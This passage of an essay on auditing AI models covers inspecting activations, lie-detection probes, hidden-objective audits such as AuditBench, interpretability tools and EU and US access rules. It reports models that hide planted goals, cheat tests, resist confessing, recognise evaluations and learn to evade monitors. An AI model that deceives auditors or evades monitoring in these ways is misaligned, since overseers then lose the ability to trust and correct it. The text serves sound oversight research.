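This is the strongest of the objections when the danger is serious and inspection would reduce it, but it doesn't justify every inspection. Chalmers concedes that a sophisticated system could find many ways to evade thought logging, so logging might help least with the systems that most worry people. The danger of an AI takeover would also be a weak reason for a developer to log everything represented in a program that screens loan applications. Each inspection has to be judged by the risk it addresses and how much it would add to the evidence auditors already have.

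### Inspection for the system's own sake

Concern for a system's welfare can also be a reason to look inside it. A doctor examines an infant partly because the infant cannot describe a pain. Language models can describe pain, but they learned from text in which people report on their inner lives, and they can produce similar reports whether or not the reports match anything inside them.

Lindsey tested whether such reports can reflect a model's real internal state. To get a pattern for "all caps", he recorded a model's activations on a prompt written in capital letters and subtracted its activations on a comparison prompt. He then told the model that someone might insert a thought into its processing, added the pattern to its activations, and asked whether it noticed anything. As a control, he asked the same question without inserting anything.

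The two most capable models Lindsey tested, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, noticed and correctly named the inserted concept about 20% of the time, and only when he inserted it at a suitable layer and strength. They sometimes did so before writing anything from which they could have guessed the concept, so these reports did depend on an internal state. Lindsey nevertheless calls the ability "highly unreliable". He could verify only that a model had noticed the concept and named it correctly. The model may have made up other details, such as its remark that the thought felt "overly intense".

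In a related experiment, Lindsey put the word "bread" into a model's reply where it didn't belong, and the model later described it as an accident. When he also inserted the pattern for "bread" into the model's earlier activations, the model accepted the word as intended. Someone who had only the conversation could not have known why the model's account changed.

Other studies give more reason for caution about self-reports. MINT's review describes experiments by Tagliabue and Dung (2025) in which a model's stated preferences matched its choices under some conditions. But when they gave models an adapted wellbeing questionnaire, small changes in wording generally produced inconsistent answers. Lindsey also found that some older Claude models tended to refuse introspective exercises, and that versions trained not to refuse did better. Developers can therefore change how much a model reports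 about itself without necessarily changing what there is to report.

Companies have begun to look for signs of distress in their models. Center for Reducing Suffering's *The AI Welfare Question* describes Anthropic's welfare assessments of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos, which included cases of "answer thrashing", where a model alternates between conflicting answers. Anthropic considers it highly uncertain whether this reflects any felt conflict. Researchers could examine the activations to find out, for example, whether the model was comparing two calculations or whether a pattern associated with distress appeared at the same time. A policy against examining activations would limit them to studying the model's answers.

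Internal inspection would not settle whether a model was suffering. Chalmers discusses a possible "consciousness log" and considers it harder to build than a thought log, because there is no accepted theory of how computation gives rise to experience. Researchers might find a pattern that appears whenever a model writes about distress and still not know whether the model feels anything. Inspection is still useful for checking whether a model's report depends on the state it describes.

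### What the claim would change

Fish estimates that current models have roughly a 20% chance of some form of conscious experience, which many people would consider far too high. Suppose, purely for illustration, that such experience would give them moral status and a 50% chance of having an interest in privacy, and that reading their activations would then have a 50% chance of infringing that interest. The chance of an infringement would be 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 5%. According to MINT's review, Moret (2025) would extend moral consideration to systems with as little as a one-in-1,000 chance of deserving it. Even so, a 5% chance of what might be a minor wrong would not be a good reason to abandon an audit for serious dangers, though it would be a reason to choose the less intrusive of two methods that gave the same evidence.

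A claim to privacy would count most heavily against broad coverage, because monitoring everything would expose a system's internal states at every moment, even when no one suspected it of anything. Developers could instead examine internals when a simpler check raised a concern, or for a sample of the system's work, and delete the recordings afterwards. If reading a system's text also intrudes on its privacy, developers would need a reason to read all of it too.

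A claim to privacy would be a weaker objection to the depth of an audit than to its breadth or duration. A white-box audit could examine a few states closely for a week and then stop. Auditors could also limit what they looked for, such as by using a probe for deception instead of a full log of the model's thoughts. They would need a separate justification for inserting patterns into the model's activations or fine-tuning it, because these change the system instead of only observing it. Lindsey's tests of self-reports require that kind of access, so a welfare check might have to be more intrusive than a safety audit that only read activations.

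Some safeguards that protect companies would also give the model privacy. An enclave that released only a probe score would keep people from reading the rest of the model's activations. Synthetic prompts would not help, because the model processes them just as it does real ones. Asking the model for consent would be courteous, and its answer might be worth recording, but auditors could not rely on that answer without a way to check what it was based on.

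## How much deeper access improves what auditors find

Whether internal access is worth its drawbacks depends partly on how much more auditors find with it. Goyal and colleagues measured this with probes on three audit tasks, varying the auditor's access, data and computing power together. Access to internals barely improved a fairness audit, but auditors needed more than the reported decision to catch a developer who swapped one answer for another. Access to internals also made lies much easier to detect if they resembled the lies in the probes' training data. Auditors searching for a model's hidden goals have had more mixed results, and have often failed to use what they saw inside the model.

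### Varying access, data and computing power together

In each task, a probe takes the place of the auditor and estimates the answer, such as whether a reply is a lie. Goyal and colleagues know the correct answers, so they can score the probe on examples it was not trained on.

They repeat this for every combination of access, data and compute on a grid. The lowest level of access is the model's output alone. The next level adds the logit or the token probabilities, and each level after that adds the activations of one more hidden layer (a layer between the input and the output), working backward from the output. Data is the number of queries or transcripts the auditor has, and compute is the number of parameters in the probe.

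A level curve connects combinations of access and queries that work equally well for auditors, as a contour line on a map connects points at the same height. If one curve includes a point with little access and many queries and another with more access and few queries, more queries can make up for less access. If the curves run parallel to the access axis, more access does not help. Goyal and colleagues hope that auditors and developers will use such curves to negotiate, so that a developer who refuses to share activations might offer more queries instead.

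### Fairness gaps

For the fairness task, Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers that each make a yes-or-no decision from five inputs, including which of two groups a person belongs to. The probe received 4 to 100 queries with the classifier's responses, and estimated the gap between the classifier's average predictions for the two groups.

More access reduced the average error by only one to three percentage points. Larger probes reduced it by two to ten points, depending on the number of queries. More queries reduced it by four to ten points for probes with at least 10,000 parameters. Access helped most when a small probe processed many queries. With 100 queries and a large probe, the outputs alone gave an accurate estimate.

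This makes sense because the gap is the difference between two averages of the model's outputs, which auditors can estimate without a probe. If they send 50 queries for each group and the classifier approves about half of each, the difference in approval rates has a standard error of ten percentage points. The result supports Cen and Alur's view that queries are enough for an audit under Local Law 144.

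### Swapped answers

In the second task, the developer controls the evidence. Suppose auditors ask how a hiring tool treats one applicant, Ann, whom it rejects. The developer instead reports the tool's response to Beth, a similar applicant whom it accepts. The probe uses Ann's details and the reported response to detect whether the developer swapped the responses.

Goyal and colleagues trained another 1,500 small classifiers for this test. To make the swaps hard to detect, they looked for a Beth who was as similar as possible to Ann and whom the classifier accepted about as confidently as it rejected Ann.

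They measured performance with AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen manipulated response a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. With only the reported decision, the probes scored about 0.5 however much data and compute they had. Adding the logit raised the score by 0.08 on average, and adding the hidden layer nearest the output raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added 0.05. That layer probably keeps details about Beth that later layers discard, which would help the probe detect that they don't match Ann.

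These averages include probes trained with only one query per classifier, which did little better than guessing. Adding queries helped up to about 100 per classifier, and using larger probes rarely helped.

The access auditors needed also depended on how carefully the developer chose the substitute. In another version of the test, the developer simply used the most similar applicant who had received the opposite decision. Such applicants tend to be borderline cases with logits close to zero, so the logit alone was enough for near-perfect detection.

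In both versions, the developer handed over real activations, but from the wrong applicant. Goyal and colleagues argue, plausibly, that many layers of activations are harder to fake than one decision. However, they add that auditors would need a sophisticated probe and many samples to check whether the activations were consistent, and the experiment did not test this.

### Lies

For the third task, Goyal and colleagues used four existing language models and transcripts from Liars' Bench, a collection of honest and dishonest replies. In each transcript, the user asks whether a simple statement is true, and a separate instruction tells the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. When asked whether Bishkek is the name of a city, Llama once replied that it is "actually a type of traditional Kyrgyz cuisine". A false reply counts as a lie only if the model otherwise gets the statement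 right.

The probe received the question and the reply, but not the instruction. The next level of access added eight numbers summarising the reply's token probabilities, and further access added activations from up to six hidden layers. The table gives average AUROC scores over 64 runs of the largest probe.

| Model | Text only, 3,000 transcripts | Text and probabilities, 3,000 transcripts | One hidden layer added, 100 transcripts | One hidden layer added, 3,000 transcripts | Six hidden layers added, 3,000 transcripts |
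|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B | 0.798 | 0.883 | 0.849 | 0.961 | 0.989 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.925 | 0.932 | 0.930 | 0.984 | 0.994 |
| Llama 70B | 0.877 | 0.915 | 0.936 | 0.984 | 0.989 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.855 | 0.884 | 0.983 | 0.996 | 0.998 |

On average, the first hidden layer given to the probe added 0.13, and each additional layer added 0.01 or less. That first layer is the one nearest the output, which in Llama is the state after the 78th of 80 layers. In the task with swapped answers, however, Goyal and colleagues use "first hidden layer" for the one nearest the input. A rule that entitled auditors to the first hidden layer would have to specify whether to count from the input or the output.

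Nearly everything useful for this task was available near the output in Mistral too. Goyal and colleagues also tried logistic regression, a simpler statistical method than their probes, on Mistral's uncompressed activations. It scored 0.994 with the layer nearest the output and 0.997 with all six layers. Mistral had seemed to be an exception because its deeper layers also helped the probes, but the probes received a compressed version of each layer, with 256 numbers in place of 5,120.

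Compute made little difference. With 3,000 transcripts, a probe 25 times as large scored at most 0.035 higher.

A probe with a very high AUROC can still raise many false alarms if lies are rare. Suppose a probe catches 95% of lies and wrongly flags 5% of honest replies. If one reply in 1,000 is a lie, the probe will flag about 53 honest replies for every lie it catches. Auditors could use the probe to choose which replies to investigate, but they could not treat each flag as a finding.

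### Trading transcripts for access

The Mistral results show most clearly how deeper access can substitute for more transcripts. A probe using text and token probabilities needed 3,000 transcripts to score 0.883. When it could also use one hidden layer, it needed only 180 to score 0.884. Access to that layer therefore reduced the number of transcripts the auditor needed by about 2,800.

The number of transcripts a hidden layer can replace depends on the target score. To score about 0.85 on Mistral, a probe needed about 1,000 transcripts without a hidden layer and 100 with one. But no probe without hidden layers came close to the 0.961 achieved with one hidden layer and 3,000 transcripts, so at that level more transcripts did not make up for the missing layer in the tests.

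The benefit of deeper access also varies between models. On Gemma, 3,000 transcripts without hidden layers worked about as well as 100 transcripts with one hidden layer. On Llama and Qwen, the 3,000 transcripts worked less well than the 100, and on Qwen the difference was large. Whether an auditor concludes that more data can replace access might therefore depend on which model they test.

More varied data might have narrowed these differences. Each model had fewer than 500 statements, with 6 to 12 transcripts per statement. By 1,800 transcripts, the probes for Mistral and Llama had used every statement available for training, and further transcripts only repeated those statements in other forms. The auditor also needs labelled transcripts. Labelling a lie takes further queries to find out what the model answers when nobody tells it to deceive, so 3,000 labelled transcripts require more than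 3,000 queries.

### Unfamiliar lies

Goyal and colleagues then tested the same probes, without retraining, on other types of lie from Liars' Bench. In one, a user states a harmful purpose and asks whether the model knows the answer to a dangerous question, and the model falsely says it doesn't. In another, the model deliberately picks the wrong answer to such a question. In the last, it misdescribes its character, for example by claiming to be selfish when it otherwise consistently calls itself supportive.

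With the most data and access, the probes averaged 0.99 on the familiar type of lie but only 0.67 on the new ones. The next table gives their average scores after training on 3,000 transcripts. Liars' Bench does not have every type of lie for every model.

| Type of lie | Model | Text only | Six hidden layers added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denying knowledge | Mistral | 0.405 | 0.678 |
| Denying knowledge | Llama | 0.539 | 0.559 |
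| Denying knowledge | Qwen | 0.628 | 0.870 |
| Picking a wrong answer | Mistral | 0.455 | 0.471 |
| Picking a wrong answer | Llama | 0.411 | 0.492 |
| Picking a wrong answer | Qwen | 0.530 | 0.743 |
| Misdescribing itself | Llama | 0.725 | 0.806 |
| Misdescribing itself | Gemma | 0.654 | 0.793 |

Adding hidden layers often helped the probes, but less reliably than before. When Llama and Mistral picked wrong answers, the probes did best with text and token probabilities (0.570 and 0.558), and adding hidden layers brought the scores back to about chance. Qwen's high score for denials also seems to depend partly on wording. It fell from 0.870 to 0.624 when Goyal and colleagues kept only the replies that denied knowledge, so that honest and dishonest replies sounded alike.

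Increasing the training data from 100 to 3,000 transcripts lowered the scores of probes with hidden layers by 0.015 to 0.028 on average across the new types of lie, probably because these probes had learned details specific to the lies they were trained on.

One such detail may be the instruction to deceive. Goyal and colleagues obtained the activations by running each transcript through the model with its original instructions in place. The probes never received the instructions as text, but the activations could contain traces of them. This would explain why Llama's probes did best on lies about its own character, where the model may also have been told to lie. Part of the benefit of hidden layers may therefore have come from traces of an instruction that auditors of a real system could simply ask to read.

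### What the grid does not measure

The classifiers in the first two tasks have only 865 weights each, compared with about 70 billion in the Llama model, so the results for fairness and swapped answers may not hold for large models. The lie task uses large models, but it covers only one audit question and uses benchmark data.

All the scores are lower bounds on what auditors could achieve, because someone with the same resources might design a better probe or use a different method. This matters most for the text-only results, where the probe received a compressed count of the words in each question and reply, without their order. A person or a language model who read the reply about Bishkek would know it was false. Goyal and colleagues' results therefore probably overstate how much hidden layers would add for a capable auditor on this type of lie.

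The study also measures only the benefit of reading activations, not what auditors could learn by changing them, using gradients, fine-tuning the model or reading company records. Auditors cannot run the whole exercise during a real audit because it requires complete access and known answers. Researchers would have to work out the curves on other models first and hope that they apply to the model being audited.

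### Probes compared with black-box monitors

A better test of the value of internals is to measure how much adding a probe's results improves a black-box monitor, which reads only a model's text. Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim ran this test in 2025 and, according to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), tried several ways to combine the two. The probes were trained on activations from models instructed to be honest or dishonest about plain facts.

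Goyal and colleagues report a weak advantage for white-box probes over black-box ones. They also confirmed that the probes relied on spurious correlations, using features that happen to accompany deception in the training data but are not part of it.

*Telling FIBS* (2026) describes the results of comparing probes with black-box monitors as mixed overall. Probes have matched or beaten black-box monitors at several tasks, including predicting from a chain of thought whether the final response will be safe, and detecting "strategic dishonesty", where a model lies in response to an unsafe request. *Telling FIBS* suggests that different forms of deception may have different internal representations, in which case a probe trained on one form would miss others. It therefore trains its own probes on a more varied set of falsehoods.

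Goyal and colleagues report that Liars' Bench found that existing lie detectors systematically fail on some types of lie, especially when the transcript alone does not reveal the lie. Auditors most need access to the model's internals in those cases.

### Searching for a hidden objective

Auditors often have to find a problem without knowing what it is, which is harder than judging whether a given reply is a lie. In 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in the system that scored it, and asked four teams to discover what was wrong. Three succeeded. According to Goyal and colleagues, access to the weights and training data led to the objective, while access through an ordinary interface did not.

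This experiment is some of the best evidence that auditors find more with wider access, because the teams carried out a realistic search without knowing the answer. But it does not separate the benefit of white-box access to the weights from that of outside-the-box access to the training data. A team with both might have found the objective from the data alone. Separating the two would have required some teams with only the weights and others with only the data. The single failure by the team with neither is also weak evidence, since another team might have asked better questions.

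*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, May 2026) examines models that secretly favour one politician. It reports that fixed black-box tests never detected the loyalty when auditors did not know which politician the model favoured, and detected it in at most 17% of attempts when they did. The study included no white-box methods, so it does not show whether access to internals would have helped.

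### AuditBench

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) provide a more direct comparison in *AuditBench*. They gave each language model one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secretly favouring Russia's interests or always deferring to users. They taught each behaviour in two ways, with documents describing it or with conversations demonstrating it. They then trained the models not to confess, again in two ways, which made 56 models.

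An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model. It could always chat with the model, and in most tests it also had one extra tool. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right. Sheshadri and colleagues tested each combination of tool and model 16 times.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools were all black-box and used a second language model to write many varied prompts. The best had the model continue plain text outside the chat format, which raised the success rate to 58.0%. Another had the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply (53.2%), and the third supplied the opening words of the model's reply (51.6%). An auditor limited to an ordinary chat service could not use these tools.

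The white-box tools helped only on the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On these models, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations, and they lowered the success rate by more than three percentage points on models with the stronger training. Steering the model towards honesty was the least useful white-box tool. It reduced the overall success rate to 22.3%, partly because the steered models often admitted to faults they did not have, which led the agent to pursue false leads.

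Results were more encouraging in some individual cases. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when users asked about particular laws. With chat alone, the agent succeeded in one of 16 runs on this model. With a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into recognisable features, it succeeded in eight, because features related to AI governance and criticism of government helped it choose what to ask about. With an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words, it succeeded in 14. But it succeeded in 15 with each of two black-box tools.

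No white-box tool helped the auditing agent with a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. When the agent made the model write users' messages, however, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. With this clue, the agent succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the model had learned the behaviour.

Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could often produce the right evidence without the agent making good use of it. For example, one model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder surfaced features related to the format of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. The agent also misread black-box evidence. When conversation summaries plainly described a model becoming more and more enthusiastic, it mistook this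 for flattery.

Internals may still be useful to auditors despite these results. Three of the white-box tools used activations from only 50 general prompts, which may not have triggered the hidden behaviour. The agent was also one of Anthropic's smaller models, and Sheshadri and colleagues think more capable agents might use the tools better. They also cite Minder and colleagues (2025), whose agent compared a model's activations before and after fine-tuning and identified the subject of the fine-tuning much more accurately than agents that relied on prompts. That method requires the earlier version of the model, which an auditor might have to request separately.

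However, researchers deliberately trained one narrow behaviour into each AuditBench model, and this may leave clearer traces than a flaw that develops gradually during ordinary training. White-box tools might therefore do worse at finding flaws that nobody planted.

### Having activations and understanding them

The agent in AuditBench had the evidence but did not always recognise what it meant. In *Why not just read the AI's thoughts?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue more generally that people can look at all the numbers inside a model without being able to tell what it is thinking. They doubt that other AI systems will solve this, because a weak system would struggle to interpret a stronger one, and a system strong enough to do so might itself be dangerous.

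Researchers have tried to close the gap by training models to translate activations into English. One such system, the natural language autoencoder, has two parts. The first writes an explanation of an activation vector, and the second tries to rebuild the vector from the explanation alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt vector points in nearly the same direction as the original.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026), a single-author draft, tested whether these explanations would help someone tell a true account of an activation from a false one. Instead of a human reader, it used the part of the system that rebuilds vectors to turn each account into a vector, then checked which vector was closest to the real activation.

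True accounts won all 320 comparisons against false ones that described activations from other conversations. They won only 60.2% of the time against fluent rewrites that made one claim false. With 35 accounts and a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, that result is hard to distinguish from the 50% expected by chance.

Suppose a model is working out the capital of the state containing Dallas. The explanation might show an auditor that the activation came from a question about American cities rather than cooking, but not whether the model was representing Texas or Oklahoma. Training only requires the explanation to be good enough to rebuild the vector, not to rule out the wrong state.

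Denamganaï's test covers one released system and a small number of accounts. It should also have been easier than a real audit, because the stand-in reader could compare each account with the true activation, and the claims were about the content of the conversation. Auditors usually want to know what a model plans or intends, which is much harder to check. He suggests that developers test these systems against false accounts that are as detailed as the true one, and include such comparisons in training.

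### Reading selected representations

Auditors may not need to understand every number inside a model. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, presents evidence that models do much of their deliberate reasoning with a small set of representations. The term "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory that information becomes available for thought and speech when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes at once.

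To find these representations, the paper introduces the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which estimates which words an activation would, on average, make the model more likely to say, now or later. For each layer, researchers calculate how much a small change there alters the model's final state, and average the result over many positions in 1,000 prompts. They can then turn any activation from that layer into a ranked list of words:

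word scores = softmax(output weights × normalised(average effect × activation))

The "average effect" is a table of numbers that stays the same for every input, and the output weights are those the model uses to choose its next token. When told to count to five and introspect deeply, Claude Sonnet 4.5 only counted. Meanwhile, the lens showed words such as "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer.

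Most of the model's features lie outside this set. When researchers suppressed the set, the model still wrote fluently and understood its input, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. If the same holds for other models, auditors could learn a good deal about a model's deliberate plans from a short list of words at each position. The developer could supply those lists without sharing the raw activations, although someone would first need access to the model's gradients to build the lens.

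The paper also reports evidence that further queries cannot provide. During safety tests, words such as "fake" and "fictional" sometimes appeared in the readout, which suggests that the model had recognised the test. When researchers removed these representations, the model could show malicious tendencies that it had not shown before. In a model trained to write malicious code, the lens revealed the words "secretly" and "trick".

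These findings support giving auditors some access to internals, including permission to change activations, but they don't justify relying on the lens alone. The paper calls the lens approximate and incomplete. In its basic form it finds only concepts that match a single token, and its readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. If a model's reasoning about deception lay outside the set, or the lens missed it, an auditor would see nothing unusual. A suspicious word in the readings is therefore a good reason to investigate further, but finding none is much weaker evidence that the model is safe.

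### Training against the signal

Any signal also loses value as evidence if developers train a model to avoid triggering it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training a model against a detector for bad thoughts may teach the model to hide those thoughts without removing them.

Suppose one model in ten is deceptive, and a probe flags 90% of deceptive models but only 5% of honest ones. If the probe doesn't flag a model, the chance that the model is deceptive falls from 10% to about 1%. Now suppose developers train all the models until the probe flags only 5% of each group, and the deceptive ones learn to hide their deception rather than become honest. The probe raises far fewer alarms, but a model it doesn't flag still has a 10% chance of being deceptive, so auditors learn nothing from the lack of an alarm.

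Training can also change a model's internals and its behaviour together. The global workspace paper describes training a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Afterwards, words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the readout even without an interruption, and the model behaved better. Removing those representations largely reversed the improvement, so they were affecting the model's behaviour. To judge how much to rely on a reading, auditors need to know which signals the developer used in training. They can learn this from training records or staff, but not from the activations.

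## What laws and developers allow auditors to see in 2026

The European Commission now has a legal right to examine a model's weights and internal states. Outside research studies, most other external evaluators depend on agreements with developers, who seem more willing to share text, records and staff time than activations.

### The European Commission's power to inspect models

*Article 92* of the European Union's AI Act (European Commission consolidated text) lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate general-purpose AI models itself instead of relying on what companies report. The office may check whether a company is complying with the Act, but only if the information it has already requested is insufficient. It may also investigate systemic risks, the large-scale dangers of the most capable models, particularly after an alert from a scientific panel that advises it.

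A compliance check therefore works in stages, much as Cen and Alur suggest. The Commission first requests documents under the European Union's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* (2024), then examines the model if the documents don't settle whether the provider complies. An investigation of systemic risk can begin with the model. In both cases the Commission must give its purpose and reasons, set a deadline and state the fines for refusing. It could not enforce these rules until August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

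Article 92 gives little technical detail, mentioning access through programming interfaces and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, dated July 20, 2026, is much more specific. Access may include the weights, the servers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while someone interacts with it. It may also include every level of access the company's own employees have.

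The regulation's article on access doesn't use the words "activations" or "gradients". But an evaluator who can inspect and modify a running model's state can presumably record its activations or add a steering vector, and one who has the weights can calculate gradients. In Casper and colleagues' terms, this is white-box access.

The main limit is that access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". The Commission would therefore find it harder to justify demanding a model's weights for a simple fairness check than to investigate a suspicion that the model hides its abilities during tests.

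Companies also may not impose technical constraints that materially impede an appropriate evaluation, and the Commission can specify a minimum speed and volume of queries. Query limits matter even for black-box tests, because at 1,000 queries a day the Commission would need a month to test for the one-in-10,000 failure discussed earlier.

The Commission can require the developer to switch off any logging of the evaluators' activity, to the extent necessary to protect the evaluation, so the developer can't learn the test questions from its logs. This legal order solves one half of the mutual privacy problem without the secure enclaves described earlier.

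The rules also protect the company's secrets. The Commission must check outside experts' security arrangements before appointing them, and the experts must commit to confidentiality. The Commission must also consider whether the experts share owners, managers or staff with an AI company, and whether they have had contracts with one in at least the previous 12 months. The company can object to an expert in writing. If the Commission opens proceedings that could lead to a fine, it generally may not disclose business secrets from the documents it has gathered. The accused company's named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may see unredacted documents, but they may not pass on the contents.

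These arrangements give very few people or organizations deep access to models. A university or campaign group has no right to examine a model unless the Commission appoints its researchers.

### "Appropriate" access in the Code of Practice

A different text, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), covers outside evaluators hired by the company. It describes how companies can meet their obligations under the AI Act, but it is optional, and a company may show that it complies in some other way. According to the Commission's page about the code, the safety and security chapter is relevant only to the small number of providers of the most advanced models.

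Companies that sign the chapter agree to have independent external evaluators test their models for systemic risk, with two exceptions. A company needs no outside evaluator if its new model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the full process. It can claim this only if it foresees no materially different danger, finds that the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks (apart from negligible or harmless increases), and knows of no difference that would materially raise the risk. A company is also excused if it searches early for evaluators, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and finds nobody qualified. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable.

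The evaluators should receive the same kind of access as the company's own testing teams. The code lists activations, gradients, logits, chains of thought and the version of the model with the fewest safety restrictions. It also lists the system prompt (the standing instructions given to the model), relevant training data and past test results. It gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most risks and methods. Companies may not store or analyse the evaluators' inputs and outputs without permission.

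The code does not guarantee white-box access, because companies must provide the listed items only "as appropriate". Its glossary defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or reducing systemic risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. A company can therefore argue that activations were not necessary for a given test. The glossary also defines best practice partly by what providers of such models accept, so if none of them shares activations, a company that offers only queries can claim to be following best practice. Charnock and colleagues object that the code calls for appropriate access without specifying what this means in practice.

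Two other requirements in the code leave companies less discretion. Tests must draw out the model's capabilities at least as well as relevant wrongdoers could. If a criminal might steal the weights, evaluators would need to fine-tune the model, because the thief could. Tests must also minimise the risk that the model deceives its evaluators. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need white-box access for this purpose, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its chain of thought. Together, these requirements would give evaluators a strong claim to more than query access, at least for models that might behave differently when tested.

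### American laws and bills

Illinois became the first US state to require annual independent audits of large AI developers when its governor signed Senate Bill 315 in July 2026, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the audit requirement begins on January 1, 2028, and that the law carries penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

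These audits examine the company's compliance. Each large developer must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and an auditor can use records and interviews to check much of what the developer promises in it. Activations would be relevant if, for instance, the company had promised to examine them before every release. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) mentions that the bill sets access requirements for the audits but does not describe them. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that developers must also disclose how far third-party evaluators took part in their risk assessments.

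California's SB 53 imposes transparency and reporting duties, and Levi and colleagues describe the audit requirement as Illinois's addition to what California and New York already had. Because SB 53 doesn't require an audit, it gives outside auditors no occasion to demand a model's internals. According to Goyal and colleagues, the law requires developers to report only "critical safety incidents", which it defines around death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The Hugging Face break-in began inside an evaluation and did not trigger mandatory reporting.

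The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal bill, would go further. It would require annual compliance audits of developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and earned more than $50 million. Those that have spent at least $10 billion and earned more than $5 billion would also have to hire a licensed verification organisation to judge whether their safety measures were adequate and whether they followed them. The organisation would report at least every six months. The bill went to House committees on July 23 (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026).

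Under the bill, auditors would get timely access to all "materials, records, personnel, systems" and other information reasonably necessary for their work. The access provisions don't mention weights or activations, though the bill elsewhere requires developers to protect weights from theft and tampering. "Systems" is broad enough to cover a model's internals, but an auditor would have to show that access to them was reasonably necessary. Verification organisations might find this easier, because they would submit their proposed methods to the Department of Commerce when applying for a licence. If an organisation's approved plan included probes, it would need activations to carry out the plan.

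Developers could forbid the annual auditors to take notes or copies and require them to read documents on site. They could also impose security rules on verification organisations, but only rules narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential information. Verification organisations would have to describe any material limit on their access in their reports.

| Text | Technical access it names | Other access it names | Status |
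|---|---|---|---|
| EU Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 | Weights, source code, hosting servers, inspecting and modifying the system's state | Documents, through Article 91 of the AI Act | In force |
| EU Code of Practice | Activations, gradients, logits, chains of thought and a less restricted version, as appropriate | System prompt, relevant training data, test sets, past results | Optional |
| FRONTIER Act | "Systems", without further detail | Materials, records and personnel | Bill in House committees |

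The European texts are more specific than the American bill about the model but less specific about the company. An auditor may well need information about both, since activations alone don't show which signals the developer used in training.

President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence in late September 2026. The companies promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. The promise is voluntary, and Reuters reports that the accord did not specify how the reviews should be done. The accord therefore leaves open whether auditors should have access to a model's internals.

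### What evaluators receive in practice

Time is often the tightest limit. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate Astra before its public release. It reduced the scope of its assessment to fit that schedule, but then received only four days. SecureBio disclosed this under AEF-1, a voluntary standard for the conditions in which evaluators work. The standard notes that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

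Deeper access is less valuable when an audit is short, because building and checking a probe takes time. A team with four days would probably do better to spend them querying the model, even if the company offered access to every layer.

A review can also cover less than its publicity suggests. In its recent review of Claude Opus 5.5, METR considered whether the model could speed up AI research, but said that its summary did not assess whether the model follows its intended goals and constraints. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, METR worked unpaid, Anthropic could review and edit the summary, and METR approved the final text.

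Evaluators can use white-box methods on the most advanced models. Apollo Research cites Anthropic's Mythos Preview as a model whose alignment tests included steering its activations. But Apollo was calling for outside evaluators to have this kind of access, which suggests that they usually lack it.

Evaluators have little leverage to get more access. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that AI companies "have all the bargaining power". He wants the law to require third-party evaluations and specify how extensive they should be.

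### The Hugging Face investigation

The most detailed public record of an outside investigation comes from the break-in at Hugging Face. Goyal and colleagues summarise its terms as three researchers, six days, seven agreed questions and no queries to the main model. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, confirm these terms and add details that make some limits look less severe and others more severe. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI.

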